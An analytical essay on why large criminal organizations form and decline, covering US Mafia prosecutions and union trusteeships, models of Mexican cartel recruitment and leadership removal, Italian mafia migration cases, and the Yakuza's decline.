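Prosecutors took about ten years to learn to use the law. In 1980 the FBI's New York office gave each of the city's five families its own team of agents. Investigators recorded more than 4,000 hours of conversation. In 1986 a jury convicted the bosses of three families of running the Commission and the concrete club, and each was sentenced to 100 years in prison. By the FBI's count, courts across the country convicted 19 bosses, 13 underbosses and 43 captains between 1981 and 1988.

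### Removing people and removing opportunities

These convictions did not by themselves end Mafia control of the unions. The Genovese family had controlled Local 560, a large Teamsters branch in New Jersey, since the 1950s. In 1982 prosecutors sued the local under RICO's civil provisions, which let a judge put a union under an outside trustee. FBI microphones then recorded a member of the local's board planning to "lay low for eighteen months" until the trustee left. A Genovese captain chose another official, Michael Sciarra, to run the local for the family.

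The judge barred Sciarra from the 1988 election for president. The members elected his brother instead, in a vote the court found fair. The new board hired Sciarra as a business agent, and he was soon running the union. In 1990 the judge barred him from holding any union position. So the family kept its influence after losing its original officials, and only years of supervision could stop it from replacing them.

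The Justice Department brought about twenty more suits of this kind over the next two decades, according to Jacobs and Stohner (2003). A 1988 suit put the whole Teamsters union under federal oversight until February 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *Teamsters Say Goodbye to U.S. Oversight 30 Years After Takeover*). Jacobs and colleagues judged the early results of such trusteeships mixed, because the people who had long run the unions were reluctant to give up power.

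Carting is the best case for separating the effect of prosecutions from the effect of closing the opportunity. Reuter counted 14 criminal investigations between 1956 and 1984, and the ring survived all of them. After prosecutors indicted 55 Brooklyn firms in 1974, the city renewed their licenses and fined them $500 a truck, less than 1 percent of what they were alleged to overcharge each year. Reuter thought such cases might help the ring, because headlines about mobsters scared off honest competitors. The danger to competitors was real. When Brooklyn's district attorney started an undercover carting firm in 1972, it met with threats or damage.

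In 1996 the New York City Council set up a commission to license carters, with fingerprinting and background checks. It also limited contracts to two years and let customers of unlicensed firms leave on 30 days' notice. A carter could then hardly sell the right to serve a customer for 40 months' billings, because the contract would end within 24 months and anyone could bid for the next one.

More than 90 private carters now operate in the city, and the sanitation department describes the industry as having been "overly competitive", according to the New York City Comptroller's *Review of the Department of Sanitation's Commercial Waste Zone Request for Proposals*. New indictments came shortly before the licensing law, so prosecutions also helped break up the ring. But forty years of investigations without effective licensing had failed to do so.

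The Mafia lost some opportunities for reasons other than prosecution. The Cato Institute points out that state lotteries took customers from the numbers racket, and credit cards took them from loan sharks. Recruitment also suffered as Italian neighborhoods shrank, according to Ronald Goldstock, who directed the state's Organized Crime Task Force. He also thought newer members were greedier and less loyal, but Jacobs and colleagues suspect that he was comparing them with a romanticized view of older ones. In *The decline of the American Mafia*, Reuter (1995) blamed both the Mafia's own conservatism and the federal campaign, and considered the Mafia almost finished as a major force in American crime.

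Prosecutions probably explain why the Mafia's leadership fell apart so quickly in the 1980s. Licensing, court supervision and legal competition seem to have mattered more than prosecutions in keeping new leaders from rebuilding the old rackets, as Local 560's controllers had tried to do.

### What remains

The New York families still exist. *Gambling scandal involving NBA figures shows how mob has made a comeback* (DeStefano, 2025) quotes experts who see a revival in recent indictments. *Angelo Ruggiero Jr., of Queens, Nicholas Minucci, of East Northport, plead guilty* (DeStefano, 2026) reports that two men pleaded guilty in July 2026 in a case about rigged card games in Manhattan, Las Vegas and East Hampton, which prosecutors linked to three of the five families. Cheating at cards can be profitable, but it doesn't give a family control over an industry.

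The Mafia still turns up in construction, which still has many small subcontractors and tight deadlines. The City (2023) described charges that subcontractors on seven Manhattan high-rises had rigged bids and paid kickbacks, and that much of the money went to a reputed Gambino captain and two associates. A former prosecutor told The Real Deal that the Mafia's influence was not as "systematic or unbridled" as it had been decades earlier.

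Recent accusations in carting look more like plain extortion. According to The Chief, prosecutors alleged that Gambino associates demanded $1,000 a month from the owner of one company and showed him a metal bat. When he stopped paying, one of them allegedly set fire to the steps of his home and attacked an employee with a hammer. The old ring seldom needed violence, because carters profited from it and believed the threats. Today's racketeers may have less to offer and a weaker reputation. But police notice violence more easily than a quiet agreement, so the cases that reach court may overstate how much racketeers rely on violence.

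## Recruiting faster than members are lost: the Mexican cartels

Mexico's cartels recruit thousands of people every year because they lose thousands to rivals and the police. The American Mafia, by contrast, restricted its membership on purpose and later had trouble finding suitable recruits. The cartels needed large numbers of gunmen once their official protection had broken down, and the cocaine profits that had moved to them from Colombia helped pay them.

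By Reuter's reasoning, a group that hires so many people should suffer badly from informers. The cartels reduce this danger by working through local cells. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) describes how each cell earns money in its own territory and hands it to a lieutenant, who deals with the top leaders. The lookouts at the bottom, known as hawks, probably know little that would help convict anyone important.

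Cartels also pay new members little. After soldiers killed the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel in February 2026, the authorities allegedly found records in his cabin showing that low-level members earned as little as $140 a week. Small Wars Journal's *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (2026) notes that entry-level cartel jobs still pay at least 50 percent more than the minimum wage. The cartel forces other recruits to join.

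### Working backwards from losses

*Reducing Cartel Recruitment Is the Only Way to Lower Violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) contains the best-known estimate of how many people work for the cartels. The estimate starts from how many members they lose, based on Mexico's official figures for murders, missing people and prison admissions over ten years. It assumes that cartel members killed by other cartels made up 10 percent of murdered and missing people, and that cartel members made up 5 percent of people entering prison. Under these assumptions, about 50,000 cartel members were killed and 55,000 were arrested.

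They also needed to know who was fighting whom. A Mexican government research agency had used newspapers and blogs about the drug trade to list 150 groups active in 2020, with their allies and rivals. Some operated in most of the country, but 79 of the 150 had no recorded rival and were mostly local gangs.

The model describes how the membership of each group, Cᵢ, changes from week to week, where C is the membership of all the groups together:

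change in Cᵢ = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θCᵢ × Σ(CⱼSᵢⱼ) − ωCᵢ²

| Term | What it covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ρCᵢ | Recruitment | Every group recruits at the same rate per member |
| ηCᵢ/C | Arrests | Police arrest 110 members a week in total, spread across groups by size |
| θCᵢ × Σ(CⱼSᵢⱼ) | Killings by rivals | Deaths rise with the size of both groups and the number of states where they fight, and fall if the group has allies |
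| ωCᵢ² | Dropouts and splits | Larger groups are harder to hold together |

Prieto-Curiel and his coauthors then looked for the recruitment rate, starting membership and other values that best reproduced the assumed deaths and arrests. They estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022.

| Year | Members at start | Recruits | Killed | Arrested | Members at end |
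|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 115,400 | 13,900 | 3,600 | 5,700 | 120,000 |
| 2016 | 135,500 | 16,100 | 4,600 | 5,700 | 141,200 |
| 2020 | 160,200 | 18,500 | 5,900 | 5,700 | 167,100 |

The ten largest of the 150 groups had more than half the members. Jalisco had around 30,000 and Sinaloa about 18,000, while many of the smallest had about 200. Fights among the ten largest caused 15 percent of the deaths, and fights between those ten and the other 140 caused more than half.

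### Doubling in twenty years

A later version of the model, in Prieto-Curiel (2025), *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work*, treats all the cartels as one population, A:

dA/dt = rA − eA − cA − wA²

Here *r* is the rate at which the cartels recruit members, *e* and *c* are the rates at which they lose members to arrest and to killings, and *w* sets how many retire. This version puts membership at about 183,000 in 2025 and 240,000 in 2035.

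The cartels gain about 19,000 recruits a year and lose about 13,000 members. This net gain of 6,000 increases a force of 175,000 by 3.4 percent a year. If that rate continued, membership would double in about 20 years.

The cartels' growth is the fairly small difference between the large number of members they recruit and the large number they lose, so a modest change in either has a large effect on growth. A tenth fewer recruits would cut growth by about a third. Growth would stop if recruitment fell by about a third or losses rose by nearly half.

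### A critical size

The 2023 version also implies that the cartels had to reach a certain size before they could outgrow the police. The following is arithmetic from the model, not something anyone has observed in Mexico. Police arrest a fixed 110 members a week however many there are, but recruitment rises with membership. The model's totals imply about 0.0021 recruits per member per week. Ignoring killings and retirements, recruits and arrests balance when

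0.0021 × members = 110

which gives a critical size of roughly 52,000 members.

| Members | Recruits a week | Arrests a week | Weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 42 | 110 | −68 |
| 52,400 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 110 | +100 |
| 175,000 | 368 | 110 | +258 |

A force of 100,000 would keep growing because each member's risk of arrest falls as membership rises, while a force of 20,000 would shrink faster and faster until it disappeared.

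The exact threshold is uncertain. The paper gives a recruitment rate of 0.00252, which would lower the threshold to about 44,000, but that rate does not match the paper's recruitment totals. Including killings would raise the threshold to about 60,000.

The threshold helps explain why, in the paper's model, doubling arrests would still leave the cartels 6 percent larger by 2027. That would raise the threshold only to about 105,000 members, a size the cartels passed long ago. At their 2022 size, they would gain 368 recruits a week and lose about 340 members, 220 to arrest and about 120 to killings. Tripling arrests would raise weekly losses to about 450, and the cartels would shrink.

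The 2025 version has no such threshold. Arrests are proportional to membership, so a group of 1,000 and a group of 100,000 lose the same share of their members each year. Any group that recruits faster than it loses people can therefore grow from a small start.

Real policing is probably somewhere between the two versions. Police have a limited number of investigators and cells, as the earlier version assumes, but a larger cartel also gives them more people to catch and more informers. The difference matters for policy because, if police capacity is fixed, stopping a group early is far easier than shrinking it later.

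### How far to trust the estimate

In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (Rojas, 2023), the mathematician Raúl Rojas criticized the 2023 model. His most serious objection is that the cartels' size cannot be estimated from their losses alone. If they need 1,000 recruits to replace their losses, that could be 1 percent of 100,000 members or 2 percent of 50,000. Ten years of data can narrow down the size only if killings depend on it in the way the equation assumes.

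Rojas also objects to how the model divides members among the groups. In 2012, where the model starts, the second-ranked group is half the size of the first, the third-ranked group is a third the size of the first, and so on down to the 150th. The simulated groups no longer follow this pattern by 2022, so he asks why they should have followed it in 2012.

The model also has 150 × 149 = 22,350 terms for how badly each of the 150 groups hurts each of the others. Prieto-Curiel and his coauthors calculated these terms with a formula instead of estimating each one separately. The formula uses the number of states where two groups fight and the number of allies each has, based on news reports from a single year. This makes the model less flexible than one with 22,350 separately estimated terms, but the formula is still a guess, and alliances change quickly. The estimates for individual cartels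 are therefore less reliable than the total.

The total is also fairly uncertain. The range of 160,000 to 185,000 comes from varying the assumed number of deaths and arrests by about a fifth in each direction. Nobody knows what share of murder victims belonged to cartels, and the assumed share could easily be off by more than that. In the 2025 version, the modeled killings equal about 27 percent of all recorded homicides, far above the 10 percent of dead and missing people in the earlier version. Yet the membership estimate barely changed, because the new version used the old totals as a guide.

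The two versions also differ on growth. The 2023 paper projected that, if trends continued, membership would rise 26 percent by 2027, to about 220,000. The later figures for 2025 and 2035 imply only about 193,000 in 2027. The 2023 paper also projected 40 percent more cartel deaths, whereas homicides in Mexico have recently fallen. Homicides are an imperfect test of that projection, because most victims are not cartel members and disappearances have not fallen.

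The basic idea is still sound, because cartels that lose thousands of members a year and keep their territory must be replacing them. "Well over 100,000" may be a reasonable reading of the estimate, but it is not enough to establish whether the cartels grew last year.

Rojas also objects to the title, which calls reducing recruitment the "only way" to lower violence. The paper compares halving recruitment, which would leave the cartels 11 percent smaller by 2027, with doubling arrests. Rojas asks why Mexico could not do both. He also thinks the model neglects impunity in Mexico, which ranked 115th in the World Justice Project's rule of law index. He argues that ending official tolerance of the cartels matters even more than reducing recruitment. The model can't represent this because a greater risk of prison doesn't reduce recruitment in it.

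### What prison prevents

The 2025 version follows individual members from recruitment to death or retirement and assumes they join between the ages of 15 and 35. Of the men born in Mexico in 1990, about 1.1 percent will have worked for a cartel at some point. Rivals kill 41 percent of recruits before they go to prison, at an average age of under 34. Another 34 percent go to prison and 25 percent retire.

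Prison takes up surprisingly little of a cartel career. A typical recruit would have about 42 years between joining and dying of natural causes. The model divides these years as follows:

| How the 42 years are spent or lost | Share | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cartel | 46% | 19 |
| Lost because a rival kills him | 33% | 14 |
| After retirement | 12% | 5 |
| In prison | 9% | 4 |

The police take almost ten years on average to catch a member, and many are never caught. The average prison stay is 8.7 years. Doubling every prison sentence would reduce the active share from 46 to 41 percent, or about two fewer active years per recruit. If nobody rejoined a cartel after prison, the share would fall to 36 percent.

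Prieto-Curiel concludes that rehabilitation would do more than longer sentences, but this compares a plausible increase in sentences with a program that rehabilitates everyone, which no real program does. The model also favors rehabilitation by assuming that every released prisoner currently rejoins a cartel and that longer sentences deter no one. It favors longer sentences, though, by assuming that members do nothing for the cartel while in prison, when some run drug operations from their cells. The safest conclusion is that longer sentences can't do much when most members avoid prison for so long.

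Recruitment in the model also depends only on the size of the cartels, not on how many young men there are. About 1.35 million men belong to the 1990 generation, but only 0.9 million boys were born in 2024. When those boys reach recruiting age around 2040, the cartels will have to attract a larger share of them to recruit as many people as before.

### Police or social programs

Another study, *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025), tested whether Mexico could reduce recruitment by spending differently. It modeled the two largest cartels and a government that can pay for security forces or social programs. The country spends $9.88 billion a year on security and $8.84 billion on social programs for people whom cartels might recruit. The programs reach 10.7 million people, who get an average of $832 each.

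In the model, people compare a cartel's pay and dangers with a legal job plus government support. Moving the money now spent on fighting the two cartels into social programs would raise the average payment to $1,040, but it would cut recruitment by only 6 percent and end arrests. Moving the social money to security instead would more than double arrests but increase recruitment by 26 percent. The best split of the existing budget would lower the total cost of violence and policy over 30 years by 0.8 percent.

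Without a spending limit, the best plan would triple social payments and cut recruitment by 40 percent. It would also multiply security spending by seven at first and by about 16 within a decade. Even then, shrinking the two cartels would take about 14 years.

These figures depend on rough guesses, such as the assumption that cartels cause 80 percent of the cost of violence in Mexico. Even so, two of the people behind the "only way" paper, Prieto-Curiel and Campedelli, later worked on a study whose best plan spends heavily on both preventing recruitment and making arrests, which is close to what Rojas had proposed.

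### What happens when a leader goes

Mexican governments have often targeted cartel leaders instead of ordinary members. In March 2009 President Felipe Calderón's government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. Researchers have mostly judged this strategy by changes in violence, because homicides are easier to count than cartel members.

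The economist Gabriela Calderón and colleagues studied 18 removals of leaders and 119 of lieutenants between 2006 and 2010. They compared each municipality where this happened with a weighted mix of other municipalities where homicides had followed a similar path until then. In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of males aged 15 to 39, who are most likely to be in the drug trade, were 31 to 37 percent higher than expected. Homicides among everyone else rose by about 34 percent.

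One possible reason is that lieutenants fight to succeed the leader, and another is that rival cartels attack while his group is weak. Local cells may also turn to kidnapping and extortion once their superiors no longer restrain them, which could explain why people outside the drug trade suffered too.

*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015) found a larger and longer-lasting effect. It examined the first capture of a senior figure from each of the five main groups in 2007 and 2008. The homicide rate where the capture took place rose by 80 percent and stayed high for at least a year. In neighboring municipalities, it rose by 30 percent for six months if the captured man's group operated there, and hardly at all if it did not. This pattern suggests that damage to the organization caused the violence, rather than a general increase in crime.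 But with only five captures, one unusually violent city could strongly affect the average.

Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, partly disagrees. He found that violence fell at first and rose only later, as groups broke up and new ones appeared. The early fall came only after arrests of mid-level leaders, not after killings.

The three studies disagree about timing, but none found that removing a top leader made Mexico less violent. Removing middle-ranking members seems to do less harm, although Calderón and her colleagues found that it could still increase violence in places on important transport routes.

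Removing leaders also tends to produce more groups. According to Crisis Group's *Crime in Pieces*, at least 543 armed groups operated in Mexico at some time between 2009 and 2020. The Jalisco cartel began this way. In 2010 soldiers killed Ignacio Coronel, a Sinaloa leader who worked with the Milenio Cartel. Police had already caught Milenio's leader, and its members had split over who had betrayed him. The two sides fought for Coronel's business, and the winners became the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. InSight Crime, which investigates organized crime in Latin America, says it now operates in nearly every part of Mexico.

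### Sinaloa after El Mayo

The Sinaloa Cartel has always been more an alliance of groups than a single organization. In July 2024 the Chapitos, the sons of El Chapo Guzmán, kidnapped their father's old partner, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, and flew him to the United States, where the authorities arrested him and he is now serving a life sentence. His followers, known as the Mayos or the Mayiza, have been at war with the Chapitos since the kidnapping.

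The government sent so many soldiers that about 23 percent of its troops are now in the state. They have arrested hundreds of people from both sides. But the groups have made up for the arrests by recruiting younger and younger people, a local security council told the Associated Press (Verza, *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt as arrests and leadership battles reshape their ranks*, 2026).

By July 2026 the Sinaloa Cartel had split into four factions with more than 20 cells, according to *Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa* (Tapia Sandoval, 2026). The Mayos were advancing and the Chapitos were retreating. Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, or "Chapo Isidro", controlled northern Sinaloa and had sided first with the Chapitos and then with the Mayos. In October, *Two Years On, the Sinaloa Cartel War Changes Shape* (Dudley, Dittmar and Bonello, 2026) reported that he was gaining ground.

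Mexican forces captured Meza Flores and 15 of his men on November 20. The fighting around his arrest killed 11 people, according to Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11*. The Mayos could lose their advantage over the Chapitos because of his capture, but Dittmar (2026), in *Chapo Isidro’s Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*, sees no sign that the war is ending.

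### Jalisco after El Mencho

Many people expected the Jalisco cartel to break up in the same way. Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", had led it for about fifteen years when soldiers killed him on February 22, 2026. Cartel members responded with attacks in about 20 states that left more than 70 people dead. *The Limits of Decapitation*, published soon afterwards by the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that violence would escalate. It argued that personal loyalty to Oseguera had held the cartel together, and that other commanders had enough men and money to set up on their own.

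But the attacks ended within days, and there has been no internal war. His stepson, Juan Carlos González Valencia, took over. In April the government arrested Audias Flores Silva, the man most likely to challenge González Valencia. A security analyst told the Associated Press that later arrests of regional leaders had indirectly strengthened him too. The government may have helped settle the succession by removing his rivals.

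The cartel's structure may also have helped. Calderón and her colleagues had suggested that centralized groups might suffer more than loose ones from losing a leader, but Jalisco, which has a clear chain of command, survived, while the looser Sinaloa alliance fell apart. The circumstances also differed. One faction of the Sinaloa Cartel handed Zambada to the Americans, which gave his followers someone to take revenge on. The army killed Oseguera, who left an heir with a strong claim. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a cartel's structure from the effect of how it lost its leader and whether he had a clear heir.

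Jalisco can also add whole groups of members at once. The US intelligence profile *New Generation Jalisco Cartel (CJNG)* (2025) describes a franchise model in which smaller local cartels sign up as affiliates. This lets Jalisco grow quickly even when total cartel membership stays the same. It could also make the cartel fragile, since affiliates that joined because Jalisco was winning can leave if it starts to lose.

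For now, the Jalisco cartel seems to be winning. In October 2026, InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) still forecast that it would keep expanding. RUSI had pointed out that early calm proves little, because the split in Sinaloa developed quietly for years before the fighting started. But the effects that Calderón and her colleagues measured were strongest in the first six months, and Jalisco has gone nine months without a civil war.

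Homicides have fallen during the government's wider campaign, but disappearances and extortion have not, and the authorities have not retaken cartel territory. Vanda Felbab-Brown, of the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that it was too early to judge the campaign, but she welcomed a recent shift towards arresting the middle ranks who run daily operations. She considers this far more effective than pursuing only the top leaders, and counts the capture of Meza Flores, who was known for his skill at corrupting local officials, as part of the shift.

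## Testing the conditions against places where no large group grew

Most research on large criminal groups covers the ones that succeeded, such as the five long-lived mafias that Reuter and Paoli (2020) treat as the standard examples of organized crime. Studying only these cases can make a condition seem more likely to produce a large group than it is. Suppose 100 regions have weak governments and mafias grow in five of them. Someone who studies only those five will find a weak government every time, even though just 5 percent of the regions with weak governments have a mafia.

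Studying places where no large group grew can correct this mistake. A condition was not enough if a place had it and no large group grew there, and it was not necessary if a large group grew without it. Many Sicilian towns, as already noted, had poor policing but no Mafia, so poor policing was not enough. The most useful places to study are those where a large group could plausibly have formed, for example because experienced mafiosi tried to start one.

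### Why enforcers may never combine

In *From Wild West to the Godfather*, Anderson and Bandiera argue that a weak state does not by itself produce a mafia. Owners may defend their own property, as in the Wild West, or hire enforcers who compete with each other. In their account, a mafia is a coalition of enforcers that limits how many people can sell protection.

Their model starts with enforcers who each guard the property around one village. Where theft is common, guarding pays well, so more men take it up until the extra profit is gone. If they combined, they could reduce their number, charge more and share the gain. But the men who gave up their territories would want a share too, and somebody would have to get everyone to agree. The cost of combining therefore rises with the number of enforcers, and a coalition forms only if

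profit from combining > cost of agreement per enforcer × number of competing enforcers

The table uses invented figures to show what this implies when the cost is 3 per enforcer.

| Region | Competing enforcers | Profit from combining | Cost of combining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 60 | 120 | 180 | Enforcers keep competing |
| Middle-income | 20 | 90 | 60 | A mafia forms |
| Rich | 4 | 8 | 12 | No mafia |

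In Anderson and Bandiera's model, mafias appear at middle levels of development. In a very poor region, many people live by theft and many others sell protection against it. The sellers would profit from combining, but too many of them would have to agree. In a rich region, there is too little theft to make combining worthwhile. Anderson and Bandiera got this result from algebra and a simulation, and did not test it on a sample of countries.

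It also helps if people already fear the enforcers. Fear keeps thieves away, so the region supports fewer enforcers, and a few men can agree more easily than many. This may be why the barons' guards in Sicily and the samurai in Japan were able to found mafias.

Once a coalition exists, it is hard to break up. Members set their own prices, so they have no price agreement to cheat on. They also share the group's reputation, while newcomers have to build their own from nothing. The coalition also pays some hangers-on, whom it can use to drive newcomers out.

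Gangs in poor American neighborhoods control drug dealing and protect residents from theft and other gangs, often because residents distrust the police. But Anderson and Bandiera point out that these enforcers have never formed a lasting coalition. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, describes the Crips and Bloods as confederations or franchises, so some gangs do share a name. He adds, however, that youth gangs lack the Mafia's political influence and range of businesses. In the model, the reason gangs haven't combined would be either their number or the small profit from combining, and nobody has measured which.

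### Bardonecchia and Verona

From 1956, Italian courts could order convicted mafiosi to live far from home, hoping they would give up crime among law-abiding northerners. The policy was a rough experiment because it sent similar men to many different towns. *How Mafias Migrate* (Varese, 2006) compares two places where members of the 'Ndrangheta then tried to sell protection.

The 'Ndrangheta succeeded in Bardonecchia, a resort near the French border with about 3,000 inhabitants. Tourism had set off a building boom there in the 1960s (though Varese's figure of 80,000 new homes in 15 months must be a mistake). A new highway and a tunnel to France also brought contracts worth about $275 million. Local builders were short of workers, and Rocco Lo Presti, an 'Ndrangheta member, supplied them with southern migrants who worked for low pay and without insurance.

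The arrangement saved employers money, but it was illegal, so neither side could take a dispute to a union or a court. Lo Presti's group kept order between employers and workers and decided which firms could work in the town. It first drove out local firms that refused to hire illegally. A parliamentary commission later estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the town's workforce had got their jobs through the racket.

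Calabrians made up a third of the voters, and Lo Presti controlled their votes. In 1995 Italy's president dissolved the town council because of mafia influence, the first such decision in northern or central Italy. The ousted mayor's political allies won almost 70 percent of the vote the next year.

Courts sent about 100 offenders to the province of Verona between 1965 and 1974, though not all were mafiosi, compared with 54 to Bardonecchia's province, Turin, between 1961 and 1972. The Calabrians in Verona demanded money from furniture makers, who had lost about 100 truckloads to thieves in 1973 alone. But these firms had nothing to gain from paying, because they sold mainly to northern Europe and the United States, where no local mafia could keep competitors out.

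The Calabrians also tried to take over Verona's heroin trade. Police estimated that dealers there sold 50 to 80 kilos a month. Most of the dealers came from the same social circles as their customers. The dealers punished cheats by refusing to do business with them again, and already had suppliers in Amsterdam, Munich and elsewhere. The Calabrians were so short of cash to buy heroin that they kidnapped ten wealthy residents between 1974 and 1978. By 1983 they had left, and the heroin trade continued without them.

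Verona had strong demand for a banned product and plenty of men willing to use violence, but no large group grew there. Its dealers, like New York's bookmakers, were hard to find and did not need an enforcer.

### Migration or markets

Varese concludes that mafias take root where a new market is growing and the state fails to protect the people in it, and that migration matters less. Verona is weak evidence for this conclusion because few southerners moved there. In 1971, people born in Sicily, Calabria or Campania (the region around Naples) made up 1.2 percent of residents in the province of Verona and 12.2 percent in the province of Turin. Verona was also much bigger than Bardonecchia, so a few hundred controlled votes could not decide an election there.

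Other places support Varese's argument better. Rome and Milan had almost as high a share of southern migrants as Turin, at 9.8 and 8.8 percent, and he found that no mafia had taken root in either. Nor had one taken root in the provinces of Cuneo, Asti and Alessandria, which are in the same region as Bardonecchia and together received 153 offenders. Dipoppa's wider study of northern Italy, *Exploiting migrants can help criminal groups expand to new countries*, found that mafias were more likely to enter cities that had both a construction boom and a wave of migration, but that migration alone did not predict their arrival.

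Milan, however, is no longer such a clear failure for the mafias. Dipoppa reports that mafias have now infiltrated more firms there than in Naples. Some of these firms may be investments rather than signs of a protection business, but if a place had no mafia in 2006, one may simply not have arrived yet.

Varese's book *Mafias on the move* also compares mafias that tried to settle abroad. Moscow's Solntsevskaya group decided in 1993 to open a branch in Rome. It failed there but succeeded in Budapest, where private business was expanding quickly and firms had no fast, reliable way to settle disputes. This comparison is cleaner than the Italian one in one respect, because the group deliberately tried to settle in both cities.

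Sicilian mafiosi also succeeded in New York and failed in Rosario, Argentina, at about the same time. According to *Mobsters get homesick too*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, Prohibition was crucial to the success of the New York families. Argentina did not ban alcohol. But the two cities differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in the mafiosi's success was due to Prohibition.

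A new market may also be closed to outsiders because someone else already provides protection there. According to the review, Hong Kong and Taiwanese Triads could not displace mainland Chinese gangs that worked with local Communist Party officials, even though the Triads shared a language with them and had more experience. Varese's earlier article cites a less one-sided account, in which Triads owned more than half of the entertainment businesses in Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong.

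The strongest evidence that migrants mattered comes from the United States, where at least 500 mafiosi fled in the 1920s to escape Cesare Mori's campaign. *The Departed* (Anelli, Pinotti and Porreca, 2025) divides major American cities into more than 8,000 small areas and identifies nearly 500 where people from the 29 towns Mori raided had settled by 1920. It links 63 percent of the Mafia leaders active in 1959 to these areas, compared with only 11 percent for random samples of areas with migrants from other Sicilian towns.

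The link could partly reflect mafiosi who came before the raids, because the areas were chosen by where people lived in 1920. But immediately after 1926, homicides in Chicago rose by about 20 percent more in such areas than in comparable ones, which suggests that the new arrivals mattered too. Because all these cities had Prohibition, the study can show where in a city the Mafia grew, but not whether it would have grown without the illegal alcohol trade. In a later article, also called *How mafias migrate*, Varese argues that a mafia's success depends on both the presence of mafiosi and a booming, poorly regulated market.

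### Customers in a strong state

Bardonecchia was in one of the best-governed regions of Italy, and its builders could have used the courts if they had hired legally. Dipoppa argues that strong states can create customers for mafias. Where the authorities reliably enforce the law, an employer who hires off the books has more to fear from a worker who reports him, so a mafia that can keep the worker quiet is worth more to him.

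Anderson and Bandiera give another reason a mafia might survive alongside a strong state. A government that cares about everyone will hesitate to guard rich people's property so heavily that thieves turn to the poor. A mafia does not care where the thieves go, so it may offer rich owners better protection than the state.

In both arguments, the condition that matters is whether particular people can get protection for particular deals. Even in a country with excellent police, some businesses may go to a mafia for protection because they break the law or want a service the police don't provide.

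### The Yakuza

Japan has had capable police and courts for decades, yet it had one of the largest criminal memberships ever recorded. Yakuza numbers peaked at more than 180,000 in the early 1960s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Yakuza Members in Japan Drops Below 20,000 for Record Low*. That figure, which includes associates, is about the same as the estimate for all of Mexico's cartels in 2022.

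The state mostly tolerated the Yakuza. Until 1992 they operated openly, and many bars and restaurants paid them. One member recalls in Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023) that his group sometimes drove a dump truck into a restaurant that refused to pay. In return, a bar could call the local Yakuza office when a drunk would not pay his bill, and men would come at once through the back door to remove him.

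Larger companies wanted other services. Skaperdas describes property developers who used Yakuza to make tenants leave. In 1991 it emerged that Nomura and Nikko, Japan's largest and third-largest stockbrokers, had helped a syndicate push up the price of shares it owned.

A Japanese law that took effect in March 1992 banned the main gangs from collecting protection money. A first offense brought only an order to stop, which one senior member thought was much better than an arrest for extortion. By October 2011, every part of the country also had ordinances restricting gangs' dealings with ordinary citizens and businesses. The number of full members fell in two steps.

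| Year | Full members |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 68,700 |
| 1992 | 56,600 |
| 2001 | 43,100 |
| 2010 | About 44,000 |
| 2022 | 11,400 |
| 2025 | 9,400 |

Membership was flat for almost ten years before the ordinances, and by 2022 it had fallen by about three quarters. This suggests that restricting the customers hurt the gangs more than forbidding them to collect. New York's garbage racket also survived decades of investigations before the city licensed the carters.

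Other things changed too, so the timing doesn't prove that the measures caused the decline. The collapse of the property boom in the early 1990s took away a major source of income. Members were getting old, and DW reports that fewer young people saw the Yakuza as an attractive career. Much of the fall from the 1960s peak probably came before either measure, since the Yakuza had only slightly more than 60,000 full members at the start of the 1980s.

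The Yakuza had 17,600 members and associates at the end of 2025, down from more than 80,000 in 2009, according to Nippon.com's *As Japan’s Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*. Tokuryū groups recruit strangers through social media for frauds and robberies, then disband. In 2025, police arrested 6,679 people with suspected links to these groups, almost as many as the 7,335 Yakuza members and associates arrested.

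Adnkronos' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over “Tokuryu” in 2025* (2026) also reports that, according to police, Yakuza members have brought some of these groups under their control, so the membership figures may understate the Yakuza's strength. But a group that disbands after a few frauds is much more like an ordinary criminal crew than a syndicate with an office.

### The cases compared

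The table compares the main cases with the five conditions. The first condition refers only to lawful property and contracts, because no illegal business can use the courts. Every growing group recruits faster than it loses members, so the last column shows instead whether suitable recruits were plentiful. "Disputed" means that the evidence conflicts or that the condition was only partly present.

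| Case | Large group? | State protection missing | Mass demand for banned goods | Captured officials | Legal businesses wanted services | Ready recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicily, late 1800s | Yes | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Russia, 1990s | Yes | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Chicago, 1920s | Yes | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed | Present |
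| Colombia, 1980s | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| American Mafia, 1950s to 1980s | Yes | Absent | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed |
| Mexico since 2000 | Yes | Disputed | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Yakuza before 1992 | Yes | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Georgia, 1990s | Yes, but decaying | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Disputed |
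| Bardonecchia | Yes, for its town | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Verona | No | Absent | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present |
| New York bookmaking | No | Absent | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present |
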